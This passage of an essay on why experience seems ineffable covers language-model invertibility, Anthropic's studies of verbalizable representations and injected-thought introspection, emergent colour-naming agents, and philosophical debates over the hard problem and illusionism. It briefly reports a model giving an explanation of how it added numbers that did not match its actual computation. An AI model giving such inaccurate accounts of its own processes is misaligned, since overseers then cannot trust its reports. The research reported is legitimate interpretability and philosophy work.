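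The proof concerns which weights would give two prompts the same vector. The distance between the two vectors depends on the weights so smoothly that it must be zero either for all possible weights or for only a vanishingly small share of them. The researchers found weights for which the vectors differ, so the distance cannot be zero for all weights. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of starting with weights that make the vectors the same is zero. The researchers also proved that the usual training method, which makes many small adjustments to the weights, has zero probability of ending with such weights.

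They then looked for coincidences in real models and found none in about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. They also developed a method for recovering the text from the activations. It tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed activations, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second. With GPT-2, a small model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The method needs the activations at every position in the text. The last vector alone should be enough in principle, but the researchers leave an efficient method for using it to future work.

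The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. There are about 2⁶⁷,⁹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 4,000 tokens and at most 2⁶⁵,⁵³⁶ different vectors of 65,536 bits, so some of these prompts must share a vector. Nearly all such prompts are gibberish, so shared vectors matter little in practice. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that parts of a language model can also turn different vectors into the same one, so the model is invertible only if we limit its inputs to actual text.

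These results don't show that a language model can report everything in its activations. An outside program can recover the prompt by running the model thousands of times, but the model has to produce its next token in one pass. A detail can therefore be recoverable from the activations without affecting what the model can report about them.

### The part that reaches words

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have tried to separate what a model represents from what it can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) calculated which pattern of activation makes a model more likely to produce each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts, so that each pattern represents a general tendency to produce that token. They mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

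In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby".

They then recorded the model's full representations of various concepts and divided each representation into a part made of these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, yet they influenced the model's reports much more than the remainder did. When the researchers swapped one concept's word patterns for another's, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did so in only 5%.

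Variance doesn't measure bits, so the remaining 93% of the variance doesn't show that 93% of a concept is ineffable to the model. The remainder might repeat what the word patterns already represent, or contain grammatical details unrelated to the concept. The method also finds patterns only for single tokens, so the remainder could include things the model would need a phrase to express.

Much of what is missing from the word patterns can also enter them when a question requires it. In one test, the model continued a story set in the past using the right tense, but the pattern for "past" was not active. When the researchers asked when the events took place, the pattern became active as the model read the same passage, and it answered correctly. The model could report the tense when asked, much as a speaker at a street market can report a detail she hadn't mentioned by shifting her attention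 to it.

A better candidate for ineffability would be information that affects a model's behaviour but that the model doesn't report even when asked. Dehaene and Naccache mention a possible case in the *External commentary* (2026) that Anthropic published alongside the study. In earlier work, Anthropic's researchers had asked a model how it added two numbers, and it gave an ordinary explanation that had little to do with how it had actually reached the sum. It didn't say that its method was hard to put into words, so failing to report an internal process doesn't by itself lead to a report of ineffability.

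Gurnee and colleagues also asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each point in some of the middle layers as the models wrote. The models still wrote fluently, but their language became mechanical and used far fewer words for feelings and sensations. The same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The patterns therefore seem to support writing about experience in general, so their effect on a model's self-descriptions is not evidence that the model is describing its own experiences. The researchers scored how experiential the language was, but not how often the models claimed they couldn't put something into words.

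### Detecting something without a word for it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, also at Anthropic, tested whether models can detect changes to their own activations. He recorded a model's activations as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. An answer counted as correct only if the model reported detecting something before it mentioned the word, because otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output.

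Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 performed best. With the most effective settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and it never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so the patterns weren't simply making the model agree.

The control experiment with random patterns is more relevant to ineffability, because a random pattern is about as close as an experimenter can get to giving a model an internal state that no word fits. Opus 4.1 detected these patterns in 9 of 100 trials, though Lindsey had to make them much stronger than the patterns for words. The model named words with no discernible connection to each other, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", whereas a model that could report ineffability might have answered that something was there but it couldn't say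 what. Lindsey suspects that the model made these words up, although it may really have detected the injection.

However, the model was asked what the thought was about, so it could hardly answer without giving a word. Lindsey also asked, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injecting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers showed signs that the model had recognised the concept. In some of the other affirmative answers, the model may have detected the injection without identifying the concept, or the injection may have made it more willing to agree that something was odd.

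*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question but grades detection separately from identification. Researchers could add an answer option such as "I detect something that I can't name" to this kind of experiment. If a model chose this option more often for random patterns than for equally strong patterns that correspond to words, its reports would depend on whether a word fitted its internal state.

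Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, writes that some claims about introspection in language models turned out to be confounded. He adds that critics of the workspace interpretation think it stretches the theory beyond its basic definitions.

### Models have read about ineffability

Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including mystical texts, love letters, wine reviews and philosophical arguments about Mary. A model that writes "I can't put this into words" may therefore only be continuing a text in a familiar way. A similar problem arises with volunteers who know what a mystical experience is supposed to involve, but it is worse for a model because it learned all its language from people who already talked like this.

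In *The Principles of Human-like Conscious Machine*, Li and Zhang propose that if a machine can describe key features of consciousness, including ineffability, without having learned about them from outside, we should conclude that it is conscious. The test is like checking whether someone has seen a rare coin by describing one side and asking them to describe the other. Li and Zhang exclude models such as GPT-4 because their training data already contains information about these features.

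Excluding them makes sense, but the test has another weakness if loss accounts are right. If the camera network with a fifth lamp had learned to use that lamp without human help, it would have learned something true about its own lamps without needing to be conscious. Li and Zhang also require other features, such as unity, but a report of ineffability would add little to the case for consciousness if information loss were enough to explain the report.

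Removing the word "ineffable" from a model's training data wouldn't be enough to avoid the confound. People also write "you had to be there" and "it's hard to explain", and a model could learn that such phrases often follow attempts to describe music or grief. Starting with networks that have never processed human language would be easier.

### Agents that make up their own words

The networks in colour-naming experiments meet this condition. In Chaabouni and colleagues' game, one network, the speaker, receives a colour and sends a single word. The other, the listener, receives the word along with two colours and has to pick the one the speaker received. The words start out meaningless, and the networks learn to use them only by being rewarded for correct choices.

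The speaker had 1,024 words available for 330 colours, so it could have given every colour its own name. But the vocabularies that developed conveyed only between 0.84 and 2.8 of the 8.4 bits needed to identify a colour, and so lost between 5.6 and 7.5. Losing this information made the networks less accurate. In the hardest version of the game, where the two colours could be most alike, the most successful pair of networks conveyed 2.5 bits and chose correctly 95% of the time. A vocabulary the researchers created by grouping the colours mathematically conveyed more, 5.39 bits, and allowed perfect play.

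The narrow output seems to cause the loss. When the researchers made the words less distinct during training, so that the speaker could send a more continuous signal, its vocabulary conveyed more. With distinct words, speakers with more internal capacity developed even simpler vocabularies. A network with a wide internal state can therefore lose a lot of information in its output, even when it has more than enough words.

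In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020), Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues also trained pairs of networks to communicate about colours, with the listener having to work out the colour from the word alone. The networks developed nearly optimal vocabularies. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) reports that many efficient vocabularies don't resemble human ones, and that those of Chaabouni's networks don't either. This difference matters for explaining human colour words, but much less for determining whether a network can detect what its own words leave out.

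### A test without human text

Chaabouni's speakers could send only colour words, so they had no way to indicate that a word was inadequate. A further experiment could let the speaker pay to show the listener a picture. Suppose there are 64 equally likely shades, an exact match earns the pair 10 points, and a picture guarantees a match but costs 6. If the speaker's four words cover different numbers of shades, the best choice depends on how much each word loses:

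| Shades covered by the word | Bits lost | Average points with the word alone | Points with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 45 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 4 |

A speaker that maximises its points will give up some of them for a picture when it uses either of the last two words. It therefore has a reason to estimate its loss, and a way and an occasion to signal it, without any human example of a speaker at a loss for words. Researchers could then vary the number of words and compare the requests for pictures with the measured loss. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* describes agents whose training considers both the complexity and the usefulness of their vocabulary, which could make the width of the output easier to adjust.

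In trials that measure requests, the listener should not see the request before choosing, because the speaker might otherwise use it as a fifth colour word. The speaker might also memorise which shades to request a picture for. To check this, researchers could block the word that covers only one shade, without further training, so that the speaker has to use a broader word for it. The speaker should then start requesting a picture for that shade if its requests depend on what its words leave out, but not if it has memorised the shades.

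A third control would distinguish failing to describe a shade from failing to see it. Researchers could blur the camera's view and let the speaker spend points on either a sharper look or a picture for the listener. Blurring should make the speaker request a sharper look more often, and a smaller vocabulary should make it request a picture more often. If it made both requests whenever it was likely to lose points, they would signal general uncertainty rather than the inadequacy of its words.

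None of these studies included this test. The colour-naming researchers studied how efficient vocabularies arise, and Li and Zhang argue from principles that a suitable machine would pass their own test.

A positive result would show that a system can learn, without copying people, to signal that its words are inadequate. This would support the claim that information loss, together with an estimate of it and a reason to communicate, is enough to produce a simple report of ineffability. It wouldn't show that the network had experiences, because a programmer could replace the network with a table that lists a word for each shade and marks the words that need a picture. The table would pass the original test, and few people would think it felt anything. A negative result wouldn't show that the network lacked experience either, because training might just have failed to produce the signal.

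The speaker's request would mean only that its word is imprecise, unlike the human complaint that "red" fails to capture even focal red. Researchers could get closer to the human case by adding a listener that has learned how the speaker's words relate to one another but has never connected them to its own camera. If the speaker uses a word that covers just one shade, the word loses no bits, but this listener still can't pick out the shade, much as Lewis's device can't recognise a pattern that it knows only from a description.

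If the speaker trained only with experienced listeners and its signal depended on the bits its words lose, it wouldn't request a picture for the new listener. A speaker trained with both kinds of listener could learn to request one whenever its words were likely to fail, even if they had lost no information, so its signal would track whether the listener could use the word. Human complaints about "red" could also come from a listener's inability to use the word, in which case an estimate of lost bits wouldn't explain them.

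## Does explaining ineffability explain away the hard problem?

Suppose information loss fully explained why people say that words fail them. Someone could still ask why a brain that loses information should feel anything at all. But people may find that question baffling partly because experience seems to escape description, in which case explaining ineffability could make the hard problem look less hard. The argument has four steps:

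1. People believe in a hard problem partly because experience seems to escape description.
2. Information loss, which is a physical process, explains why experience seems to escape description.
3. If a physical process would make experience seem to escape description, the fact that it seems so is no evidence that a physical theory must leave experience out.
4. So the belief in a hard problem loses some of its support.

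The claim about information loss is only partly secure, because lost detail does little to explain why even focal red, the most typical shade of red, seems beyond words. The conclusion is also limited to removing a reason for believing in a hard problem, which doesn't show that the belief is false. Similarly, a woman who expects rain because she misread the forecast no longer has that reason once she notices the mistake, but it may still rain. Since the first step is qualified by "partly", how much support the belief in a hard problem loses depends on how large that part is.

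### How much of the belief rests on ineffability?

Chalmers uses the term "problem intuitions" for people's dispositions to judge and say that consciousness poses a special problem. He divides the central ones into four classes:

| Class | Example | Could lost detail help to explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | Explaining what a brain does would not explain why it feels anything | Only if people confuse describing an experience with explaining it |
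| Metaphysical | Consciousness is non-physical, or a basic feature of the world | Only if people assume they could describe anything physical |
| Knowledge | Mary learns something when she sees red, and nobody else can know what it is like to be a bat | Yes, in part, because words don't convey everything about another creature's experience |
| Modal | A physical duplicate of a person could lack experience, or your green could be my red | Perhaps for swapped colours, but not for the duplicate |

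Chalmers considers the explanatory and metaphysical intuitions the most central, but ineffability has most to do with the intuitions about knowledge. If Alice's words lose much of what she feels, Bob has good reason to think he can't fully know her experience. He can also imagine a duplicate of Alice that feels nothing, but he can do that whether Alice's experience contains a million bits or one.

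These intuitions aren't universal. In a survey of professional philosophers, 36% judged that zombies are conceivable but impossible, and 16% judged them inconceivable. Chalmers found surprisingly little research on what non-philosophers think. In one study he cites, Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo (2018) found that people expect science to have more trouble explaining phenomena that involve subjective experience or privileged access to one's own mind. Privileged access differs from ineffability, since a person who alone knows which card she is thinking of can still name it.

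Failing to describe something doesn't usually make people think it is non-physical. A cyclist can't put into words how she keeps her balance, but she doesn't conclude that physics can't explain it. Chalmers tests explanations of the problem intuitions by asking whether they would apply equally to beliefs. Information loss would, since the belief that Paris is in France depends on brain activity far more detailed than the sentence "Paris is in France". Yet beliefs don't seem nearly as mysterious as pains and colours.

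In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong suggested how a failure of introspection might lead people to believe that the mind is non-physical. He compared introspection to a stage illusion in which a cloth hides a woman's head. The audience can't see her head and gets the impression that she has none. Similarly, people who don't notice that their experience is a brain process might think they have noticed that it isn't one. Chalmers objects that people don't usually make this kind of mistake. If someone in the next row blocks our view of a woman's head, she doesn't look headless, and a person who has no idea how a computer works doesn't think it is non-physical. A loss account has to explain a similar jump, from "I can't describe all of this" to "no physical theory could explain this".

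### Two explanations of the puzzlement

In *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), Chrisantha Fernando, Dylan Banarse and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind try to explain the jump. They start by comparing the optic nerve, which carries about 10 million bits per second, with silent reading, a channel about 50,000 times narrower at about 190 bits per second. They count eight bits for each character, so the gap would be even larger if they allowed for the predictability of English.

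Fernando and colleagues then add a drive to be understood. Apes can monitor their own knowledge, for example by skipping memory tests when they are unsure, but they don't invent signs to show others how something feels. People keep inventing words, metaphors and art to do this, and keep falling short. According to Fernando and colleagues, an explanation also needs an agreed description of what it explains. Since we can never fully agree on what seeing red is like, no explanation of it will satisfy us.

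The drive to be understood could explain why information loss matters to people but not to a camera. But the cyclist also wants to convey how to balance, so this drive doesn't distinguish experience from balance. One of the paper's examples is a deaf boy the neurologist Oliver Sacks met at eleven, when the boy had only just begun to learn a language. Sacks thought the boy yearned for language, which is evidence of a powerful wish to communicate but not of puzzlement about qualia. Explanations also don't generally need complete descriptions. A meteorologist can explain a storm without being able to describe every gust.

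Fernando and colleagues write in their abstract that the hard problem persists because of people's inflated demand to be understood "rather than an irreducible metaphysical gulf". Later they accept, more cautiously, that their account of people's motives "does not touch the logic of the hard problem itself". Their argument supports only the later statement, since explaining why people keep asking a question doesn't show that the question has no answer.

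Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson (2019) give an explanation that doesn't depend on lost detail. As Fernando and colleagues summarise it, the brain infers the causes of its sensory signals at several levels. It reaches middle-level conclusions such as "red" or "pain" with great confidence, because an animal that stopped to question whether a predator's beak was really red might get eaten. Higher-level conclusions are easier to revise. Someone who sees a fountain may wonder whether it contains water or vodka, or whether she is dreaming, without doubting how it looks. She is certain of how it looks but not of what explains it, and she accounts for this by supposing that she has qualia. On this view, qualia are variables in the brain's model of the world and of itself.

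Confidence doesn't depend on the number of bits, so this account applies to focal red as easily as to an obscure shade. Fernando and colleagues object that it ignores language, because even calling a beak red relies on a convention that differs between cultures. But an animal could presumably classify beaks by colour without having words for the colours. Chalmers's comparison with beliefs is a greater difficulty. People can be as certain of what they believe as of what they see, yet beliefs seem much less puzzling. Clark, Friston and Wilkinson therefore need to say what makes confidence about colours and pains special.

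### A disputed definition of the hard problem

Yoshua Bengio and Eric Elmoznino, two of the researchers behind the attractor model, discuss the hard problem in a 2025 article in *Science*, "Illusions of AI consciousness". They predict that some people will doubt that AI systems are conscious even if the systems have every feature that leading theories associate with consciousness. They attribute this doubt partly to the hard problem, which they define as explaining subjective experience "from functional or computational principles alone". They define the easy problem as finding the brain areas that are active during tasks that seem to require consciousness.

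A reply, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, points out that these are not the standard definitions. The easy problems also include explaining verbal report, and a solution to the hard problem doesn't have to be functional or computational. By the standard definitions, a computational explanation of why people report ineffable experience solves an easy problem. If the easy problem were only to find active brain areas, the same explanation would go beyond it and might look like progress on the hard problem.

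The reply adds that the hard problem is a poor reason to doubt that AI systems are conscious, because we reasonably believe that other people and some animals are conscious even though we cannot explain why they are. It gives better reasons for doubt, including developers' incentives to make systems imitate the signs of consciousness. So even if explaining ineffability removed the hard problem, we still would not know which AI systems are conscious.

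### What a realist can still ask

Realists about phenomenal consciousness can accept everything that loss accounts say about memory and speech, and still point out that the brain also loses information unconsciously. The retina, for instance, compresses its signal without anyone feeling it. According to Neuroscience News, people with blindsight can accurately identify where something is without consciously seeing it. If such a person points to a flash of light, the gesture conveys the flash's position but not its colour or brightness. Since information loss occurs both with and without experience, it can't explain why some brain processes come with experience and others don't.

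A loss theorist can answer that the theory concerns only people's judgments. Unconscious losses produce no reports of ineffability because the brain's estimates of them, if it makes any, never reach the processes that control speech. This defence is reasonable, but the theory then explains why people say they have indescribable experiences without explaining why they have experiences.

Realists can also state the hard problem for an experience that is easy to describe. Suppose a dental patient has only one kind of pain, which is either on or off, and raises a hand exactly when it is on. The pain carries at most one bit, and the hand signal conveys all of it, so the conditional entropy of the pain given the signal is zero. The dentist can still ask why activity in the patient's nerves hurts. Chalmers argues that raising the hard problem requires only the fact that there is something it is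 like to be us. We could deny that experience is ineffable, or even that it is non-physical, and still not have explained that fact.

One might object that nobody has ever had a pain this simple, and that we imagine it by drawing on our own richer pains, perhaps carrying over their impression of ineffability. If so, the hard problem should seem easier for simpler pains, but a pinprick doesn't seem easier to explain than a migraine with a dozen describable symptoms.

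Chalmers presents a third argument in *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature* (2003), which doesn't rely on ineffability. Physical theories describe structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. We can deduce only further facts about structure and dynamics from such descriptions. For example, we can deduce from the motion of water molecules that a heated pan of water will boil, because boiling is a change in how molecules are arranged and move. Chalmers claims that facts about what experience is like are of a different kind, so we can't deduce them from physics.

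The attractor model describes trajectories, basins and the information that passes between them. These are all matters of structure and dynamics, so if Chalmers's argument works, it works just as well after we add the model to our physical description of the brain. A strong structuralist, who thinks an experience's relations fix its quality, can reject the claim that facts about experience go beyond structure. A loss theorist might instead say that the claim seems obvious only because no description of structure ever seems to capture red. Ineffability could then be a source of the argument's appeal without being one of its premises. But Mary has all the information about structure and still seems to be missing something, so lost detail is an unlikely source of that appeal, and special concepts of experience are a better candidate.

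Papineau explains why, for Chalmers, the difficulty lies in our concepts and not in missing detail. We don't think of an experience in terms of what it does, so learning that a brain process does the same things doesn't let us deduce that the experience is present. In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers likewise says that the arguments about Mary and zombies start from a gap between physical truths and truths about experience. Neither argument depends on a gap between experience and words.

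In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), Papineau himself calls it highly implausible that this conceptual gap causes the problem intuitions. He defends the view that experience is physical even though we can't deduce this by reasoning alone. Chalmers notes that our concepts of belief also seem independent of our physical concepts, yet beliefs don't produce the same puzzlement. Concept accounts and loss accounts therefore both need something more to explain why people believe in a hard problem.

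### From explaining reports to dissolving the problem

Explaining ineffability means explaining why memories and descriptions omit part of an experience, and why people notice the omission. A full answer to the meta-problem would also explain why zombies seem possible and why explaining what the brain does doesn't seem to explain experience. Chalmers wants this answer to avoid terms such as "consciousness" and "qualia", because relying on them would raise the hard problem again. He counts the meta-problem as an easy problem, since what people say is a form of behaviour. Dissolving the hard problem means showing that nothing remains to explain once we have answered the easy problems.

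Ji and colleagues claim progress only on explaining richness and ineffability, which they describe as part of what makes experience puzzling. They write that their model "may not settle all questions relating to the explanatory gap". They suggest that illusionists, and realists who deny overflow, could use it to explain why people seem to have rich and ineffable experiences, while realists who accept overflow could use it to explain how such experiences arise. Because the model is compatible with all these positions, it can't be used to decide between them.

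The same may be true of a full answer to the meta-problem. White (2021) argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each main position on the hard problem can explain why people report such a problem, and that we cannot tell which explanation is right. A dualist, for instance, can say that people report a gap between brain and experience because they have noticed a real one. Irvine, who thinks there is no genuine hard problem, challenges realists to say how solving the meta-problem would bear on the hard problem.

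Chalmers is more hopeful. If experience is real and people's judgments about it are roughly accurate, whatever produces experience should help to produce those judgments. Any theory of consciousness should therefore show how its proposed mechanism leads people to say that consciousness is puzzling. A workspace theory partly does this, because information has to be widely available before anyone can report it. But availability doesn't explain why people find what they report mysterious. Adding an estimate of lost information would explain why people say "there was more than I can say", but not why they say "no physical process could explain this".

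A mechanism can also produce reports like ours without producing experience. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris wrote a simple program whose statements about itself resemble human reports of experience in some respects. Chalmers says most people would deny that the program is conscious.

### Would anything be left to explain?

Illusionists deny that the realist's remaining question is about anything real. Keith Frankish accepts that people have experiences in some sense. As *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains, he thinks these experiences have functional properties that introspection misrepresents as special felt qualities. If so, a complete explanation of people's judgments about those qualities leaves nothing else to explain. Similarly, once we know how a magician appeared to saw her assistant in half, we don't need a further theory of how the assistant survived. The neuroscientist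 Michael Graziano argues in *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) that the only two kinds of explanation now available are magic and illusionism.

Ineffability gives illusionism only limited support. On a loss account, people who say they can't describe everything they experience are often right, because the information is missing from their words. They are mistaken only if they think no possible description could supply it. Correcting that mistake would lead to what Chalmers calls weak illusionism, the view that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have. Strong illusionism denies that phenomenal consciousness exists. Chalmers and Frankish agree that only strong illusionism would dissolve the hard problem, because a weak illusionist still has to explain why there is something it is like to be us.

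A strong illusionist therefore needs to explain why people believe they have felt qualities, whether or not those qualities are hard to describe. Chalmers thinks one promising explanation starts with how we perceive colour. The visual system has no access to the physics of surfaces, so it represents colours by their positions on a few simple scales, such as red to green and blue to yellow. This makes it easy to track which objects are alike, but it also makes colours seem like simple properties unrelated to physics. Introspection may track mental states in a similar way.

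In this explanation, the brain loses information about its own machinery before it represents an experience, so the experience seems simple. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, are mainly concerned with information lost between a rich experience and a report. An explanation based on hidden machinery applies more easily to focal red and the dental patient's pain, because neither needs to contain detail that words omit.

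If one of these explanations succeeds, illusionists can use it in a debunking argument. Critics of religion sometimes argue that if we can explain belief in gods without assuming that any exist, the belief is unjustified. Similarly, if we can explain why people believe in phenomenal consciousness without assuming that it exists, perhaps we should stop believing in it.

Chalmers replies that an explanation can include something without naming it. A physicist could explain why you believe there is a table in front of you by describing only particles and light. That doesn't cast doubt on the table's existence, because the table is made of some of those particles. Similarly, consciousness might carry out some of the processes that a computational explanation describes in other terms. He also suggests that we know our experiences directly, so our beliefs about them may not need to be justified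 by what caused them.

Chalmers admits that if the same structure of processes would make people believe they are conscious even without experience, it seems lucky that they are right. He would like to remove this coincidence by showing that experience itself drives the processes behind people's judgments, but he concedes that nobody has worked out exactly how it could.

Another common objection is that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* cites Chalmers for this objection, but he rejects it. An illusion can be just a false judgment. For example, people misjudge how much of their visual field is detailed, and that mistake doesn't require a separate experience of detail. Strong illusionists extend this account to all experience.

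Chalmers thinks strong illusionism is coherent but false, because it implies that nobody feels pain, and people sometimes do. An illusionist can answer that obvious claims are sometimes false, and that illusionism predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts the prediction but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not how obvious it seems. The illusionist denies that this evidence exists. They disagree about what a theory of consciousness has to explain, so a better model of people's judgments may not bring them closer to agreement.

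Illusionists also have to explain why their view is so hard to believe, a problem that François Kammerer has emphasised. Many people accept that apples don't really have the simple red quality they appear to have, but far fewer accept that a toothache doesn't really hurt. Lost detail doesn't explain this difference, because descriptions of apples and toothaches both leave detail out.
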